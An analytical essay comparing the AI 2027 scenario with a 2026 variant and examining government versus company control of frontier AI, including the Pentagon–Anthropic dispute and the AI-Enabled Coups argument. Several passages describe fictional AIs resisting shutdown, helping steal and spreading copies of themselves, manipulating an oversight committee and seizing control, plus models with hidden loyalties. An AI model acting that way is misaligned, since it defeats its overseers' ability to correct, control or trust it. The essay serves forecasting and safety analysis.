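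A lead of a few months matters much less if research is only twice as fast as before and followers can copy most of what they see. It also matters less against a country that can hide its nuclear weapons, or one that can detect the decisive project and interrupt it. In business, a lead can be valuable even if it is far too short for any kind of domination, because it attracts customers whose payments buy compute for the next model.

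## The same scenario with a smaller lead: AI 2027 and its 2026 variant

The AI Futures Project has published two versions of a scenario about a race to superintelligence, with leads of different sizes. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), the fictional American company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other companies. In the variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind. *AI 2027* has two endings, and in one of them AI kills almost everyone. In the variant, humanity survives but loses most of outer space to AIs that do not share its goals. The smaller lead may not be the reason humanity survives, because the variant also changes several other things.

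### Where OpenBrain's lead comes from

AI 2027's compute forecast projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. The leading company's share grows from 5 to 20 percent, so its compute grows about 40-fold. The largest two or three companies each end 2027 with 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute. China as a whole has about 12 percent and puts most of it into a single national effort. In the story, OpenBrain has 20 percent, the Chinese developer DeepCent has 10, and all American companies together have 70. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025, so each would have to roughly double its share in two years to fit the forecast.

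OpenBrain leads by several months because it uses better AI for research and keeps that AI from competitors. Compute does not explain the lead if the second-largest company has nearly as many chips. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI, and a year later the company decides not to release a model that triples the pace. AI 2027 therefore relies on the first two premises of the argument for a decisive lead, that better AI speeds up research and that the leader keeps most of the gain.

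A month's lead also represents more progress as the story goes on. At the start of 2027, AI speeds up algorithmic progress two- or threefold, so a one-month lead equals two or three months of ordinary progress. The speed-up reaches 25-fold in August and 50-fold in September. DeepCent's two-month lag then equals roughly four to eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress. DeepCent also advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, so it would need about four months to reach OpenBrain's current level.

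### AI 2027, stage by stage

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, then OpenBrain's best model. By August DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain has shrunk from about six months to two. OpenBrain's American rivals cannot catch up, so they lobby unsuccessfully for rules to slow it down.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly works against its developers. Researchers find signs of this, and someone leaks their memo. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

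In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent grows to three months, and the President rejects a Chinese offer of a mutual pause. Neither the American nor the Chinese AI shares its makers' goals, and the two later agree to merge their interests in a new system, Consensus-1, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a more transparent model, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain therefore loses its lead over DeepCent. To compensate, the President uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

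| Stage of AI 2027 | Developers | Leader's margin | Who controls the leading AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | OpenBrain, at least five American rivals, DeepCent | 3 to 9 months over other companies; about 6 over DeepCent | OpenBrain |
| August 2027, after the theft | The same | 2 months over DeepCent | OpenBrain, with government staff on its security team |
| Race ending, November 2027 | The same | 3 months over DeepCent | The joint committee, though Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, manipulates it |
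| Race ending, 2029 to 2030 | Consensus-1 replaces the American and Chinese AIs | No rival left | Consensus-1 |
| Slowdown ending, December 2027 | OpenBrain and DeepCent | None in capability; five to one in compute | A committee of executives and officials |

AI 2027 has at least seven developers for most of the story. OpenBrain's five American rivals together give up about 30 percent of the world's compute to OpenBrain, which is more than it already had.

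### The variant, stage by stage

The variant begins in January 2027 with OpenBrain one month ahead of NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs in the ability of its AI to do AI research. DeepCent is more than six months behind. China therefore starts in about the same position as in AI 2027, and only OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals is smaller. China again steals Agent-2 early in the year.

OpenBrain pulls further ahead over the summer. Elaris has more compute but falls behind because it keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text, which is less efficient but makes misbehaviour easier to spot. The chief executives of Elaris and NeuroMorph privately discuss a merger to reach superintelligence before OpenBrain. The companies complete the merger in October, after the memo about Agent-4 leaks.

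By then Agent-4, anticipating that OpenBrain may shut it down, has helped Chinese hackers obtain a copy of it. The copy cooperates with DeepCent's own AI and makes that AI far more capable. The President orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4, and in early November China is ahead for the first time. The American government responds by having most of OpenBrain's compute sold to Elaris, whose model, Elara-3, looks more trustworthy.

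Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself worldwide, and more than a dozen governments start using it. Many countries now have an AI close to the frontier, but they are not frontier developers because they lack the compute to build its successor. They expect the United States to overtake them within a year.

| Stage of the variant | Leading developers | Margin | Who controls the leading AI |
|---|---|---|---|
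| Early 2027 | OpenBrain, NeuroMorph, Elaris, DeepCent | 1 month over American rivals; over 6 over DeepCent before the theft | OpenBrain, with government staff on its security team |
| October, after the merger | OpenBrain, Elaris, DeepCent | Shrinking, because DeepCent has a copy of Agent-4 | OpenBrain, until the President orders the shutdown |
| Early November, after the transfer of compute | Elaris, DeepCent | China ahead | DeepCent formally; its AI has great influence over the government |
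| December | Elaris, DeepCent | United States narrowly ahead | Elaris and the American government |
| End of 2028 | A treaty limits the speed of all development | No open race | Consensus-1 enforces the treaty on most of the world's AI chips |

China's lead lasts about a month. In December, after an Iranian attack on an American-run data centre and nuclear threats from Russia and China, the three main AIs negotiate a settlement. DeepCent's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The AIs design a version of Consensus-1 to enforce both this split and a public arms control treaty. World leaders outside the United States know only about the treaty.

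A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* objected that the scenario never explains how control of compute passes from the companies to the AIs. Another replied that this happens once an AI has enough military force on its side to stop anyone from taking its resources. Consensus-1 meets that test at the end, and it fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton if no government or other AI can overrule it. A race with a one-month lead can therefore end with a single highest authority, just as a race with a larger lead can.

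### What the smaller lead explains

The smaller lead gives the American government an alternative to Agent-4. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, shutting down Agent-4 forces OpenBrain back to weaker models. In the variant, another American company has a strong model, so the government can transfer compute from the leader to a rival. Compute transfers leave one main American developer in both scenarios, but a different company wins. The smaller lead also makes the merger more plausible, because two companies one month behind have some hope of overtaking the leader by pooling their resources.

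The 2026 variant predicts that a close race will have three main effects: companies hurry more, they release powerful models sooner to attract customers and investors, and the world ends up with a greater variety of powerful AIs.

The extra hurry makes little difference in the story because OpenBrain already spends only 3 percent of its compute on alignment in AI 2027 and has little left to cut. The comparison can therefore hardly show the danger people most often associate with a small lead, which is that the leader will cut alignment work to stay ahead. A leader that spent 30 percent on alignment when it was nine months ahead might cut much more if its lead shrank to one month.

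Early release matters more. NeuroMorph sells a model that removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The deaths, together with rising unemployment, make the public and the government readier to act when the memo leaks. But one reader of the AI Futures Project's variant argued that four deaths would be forgotten after a day in the news, and that it might take about 10,000 to change policy. If the reader is right, early release would expose people to dangerous models without making governments much more careful.

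Having several different developers could help or hurt. Suppose each developer independently has a 30 percent chance of building an aligned AI. With three developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent, but the chance that at least one fails is 97 percent, up from 70 percent with a single developer. The net effect depends on whether an aligned AI could restrain the others. The author thinks an aligned AI would benefit from human support and from telling the truth, while a misaligned AI could break laws and exploit any field where attack is easier than defence. In the story, the chances are not independent, because Elaris succeeds partly by using NeuroMorph's research.

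### What else the writers changed

The variant's second main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Agent-4 simply gives in, which Kokotajlo considers a flaw. The variant also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI better at persuading and manipulating people. Including the smaller lead, the two scenarios differ in five ways. If each of these variables has two possible values, there are 32 combinations, and the scenarios cover two of them.

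China's temporary lead depends much more on Agent-4's resistance than on the one-month margin. If Agent-4 resisted the same way in AI 2027, China could obtain a copy even though OpenBrain's American rivals were three to nine months behind. If Agent-4 accepted its shutdown in the variant, DeepCent would have no copy to learn from and might only catch up, as it does in the slowdown ending.

Elara-3's good behaviour also depends heavily on the author's assumptions. The author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team and gives this as part of the reason Elaris succeeds. If alignment had been harder and the lead still one month, the government might have moved OpenBrain's compute to another misaligned AI.

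The ending is even weaker evidence. The author chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model, but also found it plausible that the treaty would collapse, in which case the two misaligned AIs would attempt a takeover and a world war would follow. The peaceful ending closely resembles AI 2027's slowdown ending, and the author could not say whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won.

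The group has since proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The variant does not test this proposal, because its companies race at full speed until the treaty.

### Objections to a single clear leader

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the scenario for having a single leader. Harms wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and differed in important ways, and called it "very wrong" to place the leader's competitors at least three months behind. Harms acknowledged that AI 2027 predicts wider gaps as better AI speeds up research, but expected followers to keep benefiting from the leader's work through staff who change jobs, conversations at parties, published results and espionage. OpenAI had once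 been the clear front-runner but had lost that position.

Kokotajlo replied that the race had come to look more "neck-and-neck" over the previous six months and that this counted against AI 2027's assumption. He still thought the assumption reasonable, because an unusually close race will tend to return to a more typical state, with one company a couple of months ahead. That argument depends on the size of the typical lead, which he did not estimate in his reply. If leads of a few weeks are typical, a return to the average would keep the race close.

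Epoch AI's September 2026 scores partly support each scenario. OpenAI's lag of about three weeks fits the variant, while the lags of about five months for Google DeepMind and xAI fit AI 2027. China was closer than either scenario assumes it to be before the first theft. The scores cover only released models, whereas both scenarios measure the lead by the models companies use internally.

A reader of the variant suggested naming real companies, because the story would change depending on whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead and which company came second. The variant's numbers support this. When Agent-4 appears, NeuroMorph devotes 9 percent of its compute to safety, Elaris 7 percent and OpenBrain 3 percent. If NeuroMorph had started the year one month ahead of OpenBrain, the lead would have been the same size, but the most capable AI would have belonged to a company that devoted three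 times OpenBrain's share of compute to safety.

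## State and corporate control

A scenario axis that runs from company to government control has no obvious place for a private company that the government can overrule. In the 2026 variant of AI 2027, OpenBrain is a private company, but the President can order it to stop running its best model, and the government can have most of its chips sold to a rival. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the American government took two of Anthropic's most capable models off the market although it owned no part of the company.

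### Six questions about control

Six separate questions describe a developer's position better:

1. Who owns it?
2. Who pays for its chips and staff?
3. Who decides what it trains, and when training starts and stops?
4. Who can block the release of a model?
5. Who gets access to a new model first?
6. Who holds the model's weights?

The third and fourth questions make up state direction, and the others affect how much of it a government can exercise. If the government pays most of a developer's bills, it can threaten to stop paying, and if it has its own copy of the weights, it can run the model even when the company objects. Ownership may be the weakest indicator of who is in charge, although it is what people usually mean by nationalisation. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the formal seizure of a company as the far end of a continuum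 that also covers custody of models, access to them and the authority to release them.

The table applies the questions to seven arrangements, roughly in order of increasing state direction. "Company" includes a company's investors and customers.

| Arrangement | Owns | Pays | Decides training | Can block release | First access | Holds weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Company | Company | Company | State, if the company breaks a rule | Company | Company |
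| Procurement | Company | Both | Company | Company | Both, by contract | Company, sometimes both |
| Mandatory testing | Company | Company | Company | State, if the model fails | State testers | Company |
| Partial state ownership | Both | Both | Company, unless the state's shares carry a veto | Company, with the same exception | Company | Company |
| Direction under emergency law | Company | Either | State | State | State | Company or both |
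| National project | State or its contractors | State | State | State | State | State, perhaps with contractors |
| International project | Member states | Member states | Joint body | Joint body | Members, by agreed rules | Joint body |

Partial state ownership is hard to place in this order because a government with 5 percent of the shares and no veto has less control over a model than a testing agency that owns no shares but can fail the model. The entries for an international project describe what members would agree to in a treaty, but a member that hosts the data centres may be able to take the model weights regardless of those terms.

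The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the American emergency law that comes up most often. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts required for national defence and lets the President control the distribution of materials and services. A government could use the second power to reserve chips for its own project, which would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. The Act could therefore support anything from one forced contract to a national project. President Biden's use of it in 2023 was much milder: he required developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results.

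### The prediction that governments will take over

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He argues that superintelligence would decide the military balance, and that once officials believe this, they will not leave it to a start-up, any more than they would have left the atomic bomb to one. He also argues that companies cannot protect their model weights from Chinese spies without the state's help, and that such an important weapon needs a military chain of command. He expects the companies to join more or less willingly, on terms like those of defence contractors.

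The main objection is that officials may not act in time, or may prefer to buy the finished product. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 forecasting workshop where both points came up. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered the first AI to make the algorithmic research of leading teams ten times faster. Assuming someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035, they put the chance that a government-led project does so at 34 percent on average, with an average 90 percent interval of 11 to 61 percent. The policy experts gave 40 percent and the forecasters 28. The forecasting site Metaculus had a similar question at 13 percent.

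Outright seizure makes up little of the 34 percent probability that participants gave to a government-led project. They gave 14 percent to a government-led consortium of laboratories, 9 percent to a single willing contractor, 4 percent to a government laboratory, 4 percent to the nationalisation of a company midway through the work and 3 percent to legal compulsion. The last two add up to about a fifth of the total, although a consortium could also include laboratories that the government had taken over. Participants gave a 46 percent probability that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there was one, which implies about 16 percent overall.

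The participants saw data on 35 past American innovations, sorted into five groups, but the data offered little guidance. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the past advances in AI, so the forecast depends heavily on which group AI belongs to. Three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's estimate.

Under the workshop's definition, a project is government-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model to use as it sees fit. A project would count as private if the President received daily reports on the training run and could halt it, but the government never got the model. It would also count as private if the company had to hand over a copy of the finished model but trained it without interference. The remaining 66 percent therefore includes many futures with a great deal of state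 direction.

### The prediction of gradual control

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy think tank, calls one group of these futures "soft nationalization". It expects the American government to use one policy lever after another as its security concerns grow, and to resort to full nationalisation only if all of them fail. The government mainly wants control over certain things, such as cyberweapons and what reaches China, and it can get that control without owning a company or running its consumer business.

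The Cairo Review's essay describes government control as increasing in stages. The government first obtains information through reporting rules and model evaluations. It then requires its consent for some training runs and releases. Next it brings the developers into classified work and directs some of their capacity. It considers seizure only after that, or in a crisis. Officials have reason to delay a takeover because it would raise awkward questions about compensation, liability and the constitution. Four things could speed up the process: a model with a widely recognised dangerous capability, a training run that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

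This prediction is hard to test because almost any outcome short of seizure seems to confirm it. Governments collect reports from banks and test new medicines, but few people would say they have softly nationalised either industry. The idea of stages also suggests movement in one direction, although governments sometimes retreat. In late May 2026 the White House withdrew an executive order on frontier models and then issued a modified version. The prediction would be easier to test if its supporters specified which of the six answers they expect to change, and by when.

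### The prediction that companies will gain power over states

The political scientist Ian Bremmer instead expects power to move toward companies. In *The Technopolar Moment* (2021), an essay in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the largest technology companies have a kind of sovereignty over the digital spaces they build, because they set the rules there and governments depend on their services. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), which he wrote with Mustafa Suleyman, applied the idea to AI. It argued that companies become geopolitical actors in their own right because they have the chips and the expertise, and because the technology changes faster than governments can write rules for it. On this view, some of the poles in Waltz's sense might be companies.

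How the American government gets its AI offers some support for this. According to the Cairo Review's essay, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. No official decided that Anthropic should train the model the engineers work with, and the agency could not have built it alone.

But a technology company's staff, offices and data centres are all on the territory of some state, which can tax it, raid it or shut it down. The company's sovereignty lasts only as long as that state tolerates it. Anthropic disagreed with the US government's order of 12 June 2026 but began complying the same day. Bremmer's account fits countries without a frontier developer better. Their citizens lost access to Anthropic's best models that evening because of an American decision, and their governments would have had just as little say if Anthropic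 had made the decision itself.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

Simulations are another kind of evidence about what officials might do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which participants play a Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who meet to advise the President, during a crisis. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the meeting. The exercise belongs to a series with nine scenarios. Girven reports 52 two-hour runs across the series and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per run.

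In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Participants first had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures change who pays for frontier AI and what data goes into it, but the companies still decide what to train and release.

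Participants disagreed most about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass normal government procedures. Participants who worried more about losing the race than about AI's danger to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Others put safety first and would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

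The scenario's assumptions probably made a government takeover less likely to come up. The Chinese programme belongs to the state, while the American one belongs to a company that asks for help, so nobody has to decide what to do about a company that refuses to cooperate. The Pentagon faced that decision a few months after RAND published its account.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new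 wording, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

In a statement reported by TechInformed, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to end the work, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its restrictions. The last two threats conflict, because the label implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while invoking the Act implies that it is too valuable to do without. Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes senators who called this position "incoherent and extreme".

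The government chose to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never before done to an American company. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The formal notice in March was much narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on everything else, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

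The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

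This dispute falls under procurement in the table. As a customer, a government can refuse a product but cannot force a company to supply one on the government's terms. Losing the Pentagon as a customer also put little financial pressure on Anthropic, whose annualised revenue more than tripled in the same quarter. The Pentagon threatened to use emergency law, which might have forced the company to give way, but did not use it.

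The dispute also shows that a scenario about military AI needs a seventh question, about who sets the terms of use. The two sides disagreed about what a customer may do with a model it already has, which the questions about release and first access do not cover.

### Blocking a release

The order of 12 June went much further than the Pentagon's label. Using export-control powers, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.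 The Cairo Review's essay cites reports that Amazon's cloud division, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, had alerted the government.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced the end of the remaining restrictions. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. It also agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, according to DW, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Within three weeks the government had shown it could block a release and had obtained early access to later models. Anthropic still had the same owners, and it still earned its money from customers, chose what to train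 and held the weights.

Two weeks after the order, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time it had asked a domestic company to restrict a model before launch (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI said it would have preferred a different kind of release, but at first it gave the model to only about 20 government-approved companies. The limits ended in early July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official then denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light", saying none was necessary.

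The official's position had some legal support. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But OpenAI received its request just after a rival had lost its two best models overnight, and may not have felt free to refuse. For scenarios, who can block a release in practice matters at least as much as who has the legal power to do so.

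Congress could turn this improvised power into a formal one. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The evidence against Fable 5 probably would not have met that standard. But unless a new law also limited export controls, a government that expected to lose in court could presumably send another letter like the one of 12 June.

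In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman unfairly attacks Anthropic's threshold for blocking a model, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, as permission to harm up to 50. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same number to define a catastrophic risk, and a threshold for emergency action does not make smaller harms legal. Ackerman's broader argument, that such a dangerous technology should not belong to a few very rich people, is a reason to want nationalisation but has little bearing on whether it will happen.

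### Shares in AI companies

On 5 June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that each leading company give 5 percent of its shares to American public funds. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, its 5 percent would be worth about $48 billion.

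A stake of that size would give the public a share of the profits, but no say over training or release unless it came with special voting rights. It might make the government less willing to block a model, since doing so could lower the value of its own shares. A scenario writer who measured state control by ownership would count such a gift as a large step towards nationalisation and would miss the order of 12 June.

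### Chinese developers

China openly runs national AI programmes. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) names two state-backed institutes in Beijing that aim to build AGI and notes that the United States had no equivalent. But the Chinese models closest to the frontier come from companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The Cairo Review's essay calls Beijing's relationship with these companies "state steering". The government registers models, reviews companies' data and security practices, directs state-owned enterprises to build computing centres, and buys AI services itself. It has little need to own a company because it can influence one in so many ways, and seizing a leading developer could drive away the engineers who make it valuable. According to the essay, Beijing would probably consider harder measures in situations such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable company resisting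 guidance, but even then would start with tighter licensing and control over chips.

Chinese AI developers are mostly privately owned and have both private and public funding. They choose what to train within limits the state sets, and the state can block a release. The essay finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry, whereas American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon already use American frontier models. China may therefore have more power over releases than the United States but, contrary to the usual assumption, make less military use of its developers.

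The United States and China differ most in who holds the model weights. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 to itself, so the American government could have the model switched off worldwide by writing to one company. China has become the leader in open-weight models, according to GO-Science. Beijing can forbid a company to publish a model's weights, but once they are published, anyone with enough chips can keep running the model, even if Beijing orders the developer to withdraw it.

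## Who decides inside the leading developer

When the American government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two best models, people at Anthropic had to switch the models off. Governments, investors and customers depend on whoever inside a company can give its AI instructions. Counting developers does not show how many such people there are. If there were ten frontier developers and each obeyed its chief executive, ten people would control all frontier AI. A lone developer might need the agreement of its board, a safety committee and two governments before putting its best model to a new use. Counting developers makes the second case look far more concentrated, although no individual controls the AI in it.

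There is little public information about internal concentration, meaning how few people or AI systems can direct the leading developer's most capable AI without anyone else's consent. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the tax law professor Ellen Aprill, who finds it hard to judge a company's governance because the law requires so little disclosure.

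### Measuring internal concentration

Suppose a committee of ten must approve every new use of a developer's best model by majority vote. The smallest group that can direct the model is then six. But if one engineer can log in and give the model any instruction, the smallest group is one, whatever the committee's rules. The size of this smallest group is the most direct measure, and finding it requires knowing the company's computer permissions as well as its charter. Other measures cover parts of the same question, including one that concerns logs, the records of what people asked a model to do and what it did.

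| Measure | Low concentration | High concentration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group that can direct the model | A majority of a large and divided committee | One person | Counts people who always agree as separate |
| Who has unrestricted access | Nobody can use the model alone without safeguards | A few executives can | Hard to observe from outside |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | Directors whom the chief executive did not choose | Only the chief executive's own votes could do it | A board may be unable to make a dismissal stick |
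| Who sees the logs | Outside auditors, in full | Only the person using the model | Nobody may have time to read them |
| How much work depends on staff who could refuse | Hundreds of people must cooperate | AI does nearly everything | Staff may side with the chief executive |

A company can do well on one measure and badly on another. A board that can dismiss the chief executive may not learn of a reason to do so if it never sees the logs. Likewise, a veto protects nobody if its holders hear about a decision only afterwards.

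Dependence on staff matters because every person whose help a plan needs is someone who could refuse or expose it. If a plan needs n people and each would do so with probability p, independently of the others, then:

Chance that nobody refuses = (1 − p)^n

If p, each person's chance of refusing, is 5 percent, a plan that needs 100 people has a 0.6 percent chance of going ahead without a refusal. A plan that needs 20 people has a 36 percent chance, and one that needs five has a 77 percent chance. These figures assume that people decide independently, but an employee who sees colleagues go along with something is more likely to do the same. Even so, a plan that needs fewer people is clearly less likely to meet a refusal, and a company that replaces most of its staff with AI moves from the first figure towards the last.

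An AI could also refuse, but copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply. Replacing 95 people with 95 copies therefore leaves roughly one chance of a refusal instead of 95.

### The argument of AI-Enabled Coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. The group's leader might be the head of an AI company, a head of government or a military commander. The argument has three premises: AI can replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, someone can give AI a hidden loyalty, and a few insiders may get the strongest AI before anyone else.

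The premise about cooperation starts from the fact that nobody has ever taken over a country alone. A takeover needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. The Soviet hardliners' coup attempt in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An army of machines that obeyed one person would carry out such an order.

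In 2026, AI is not close to replacing an army. People still do the most important parts of model training, and occupying a capital city requires physical forces as well as intelligence. The premise that AI could replace an army is therefore weakest for a chief executive, who commands no soldiers. It is stronger for a head of government, who already commands an army and could automate it gradually for reasons that sound ordinary. Moving control of AI from a company to the state might then bring the danger closer, unless courts and legislators also gained some control.

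Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a coup, as the Forethought paper recommends. If it worked, this would be a better safeguard than human reluctance, because a model can't be bribed or frightened the way a soldier can. But it depends on who trains the model, and the insiders it is meant to restrain are the people best placed to remove the refusal.

A model with a hidden loyalty would behave normally in tests and everyday use, but favour one person's interests when it mattered. Customers, including armies, might adopt it without knowing about the loyalty. Since AI increasingly helps to build its successors, the loyalty could also pass to later models, even after the person who introduced it had left. Control could therefore become concentrated in one person without any change to formal arrangements.

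One good reply is that developers cannot yet reliably give AI the goals they intend, so a conspirator could not be sure that the model had learned a secret goal, and could hardly ask colleagues to check. Another is that customers can protect themselves by buying from several developers, since a loyalty hidden in one company's model would then affect only part of an army or a civil service. Neither reply helps much if methods for shaping AI's goals improve faster than methods for detecting them. Outside audits would help more, if the auditors can see how the company trained the model. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that a company can allow such access, although METR was not looking for hidden loyalties.

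Developers already use their best models internally before releasing them, so the premise about early access is partly true. If only a few people could use a system that could plan strategy, find flaws in software and design weapons, they would have an advantage over everyone who did not yet have access.

Rival developers limit how long such an advantage lasts. Few coups could be planned and completed in three weeks, roughly Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in September 2026. But a lead of that length would matter far more if AI greatly accelerated research. A rival would also have to know that something was wrong, and be willing to act, before it could help stop a coup.

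Laws and leaks also depend on people. Seizing power is illegal nearly everywhere, so an employee who discovered a plot could go to the police or a newspaper. In AI 2027, a leaked memo forces the decision about Agent-4. But a plot by three people and an AI has few potential leakers, and a court can act only on evidence someone brings to it. Courts, armies, legislatures and rival companies look like strong defences as long as people run them or they have trustworthy AI of their own. The argument therefore poorly describes what a chief executive could do in 2026, but it would apply to a world in which AI did most jobs and a single company supplied it.

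A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that an attempted coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. A person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the means to do so, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. If the commenter is right, the risk of an AI takeover depends partly on the risk of a human coup.

### A committee, a chief executive or the AI

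In AI 2027's slowdown ending, an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials controls the world's most powerful AI. The chief executive is only one member, so control is less concentrated than in a company with a dominant boss. It is still far more concentrated than in a democracy, and the AI Futures Project has called this part of the ending less than desirable.

Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, tells a different story about the same fictional company, OpenBrain. The story begins in July 2027. The company's AI becomes secretly loyal to the chief executive, who quietly takes over while state institutions survive in form but lose their function. Kastner assumes that the chief executive is power-hungry and leaves readers to decide how dubious that is. Kastner presents the story as one of a few that seem about equally likely,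 so it illustrates a danger without estimating its probability.

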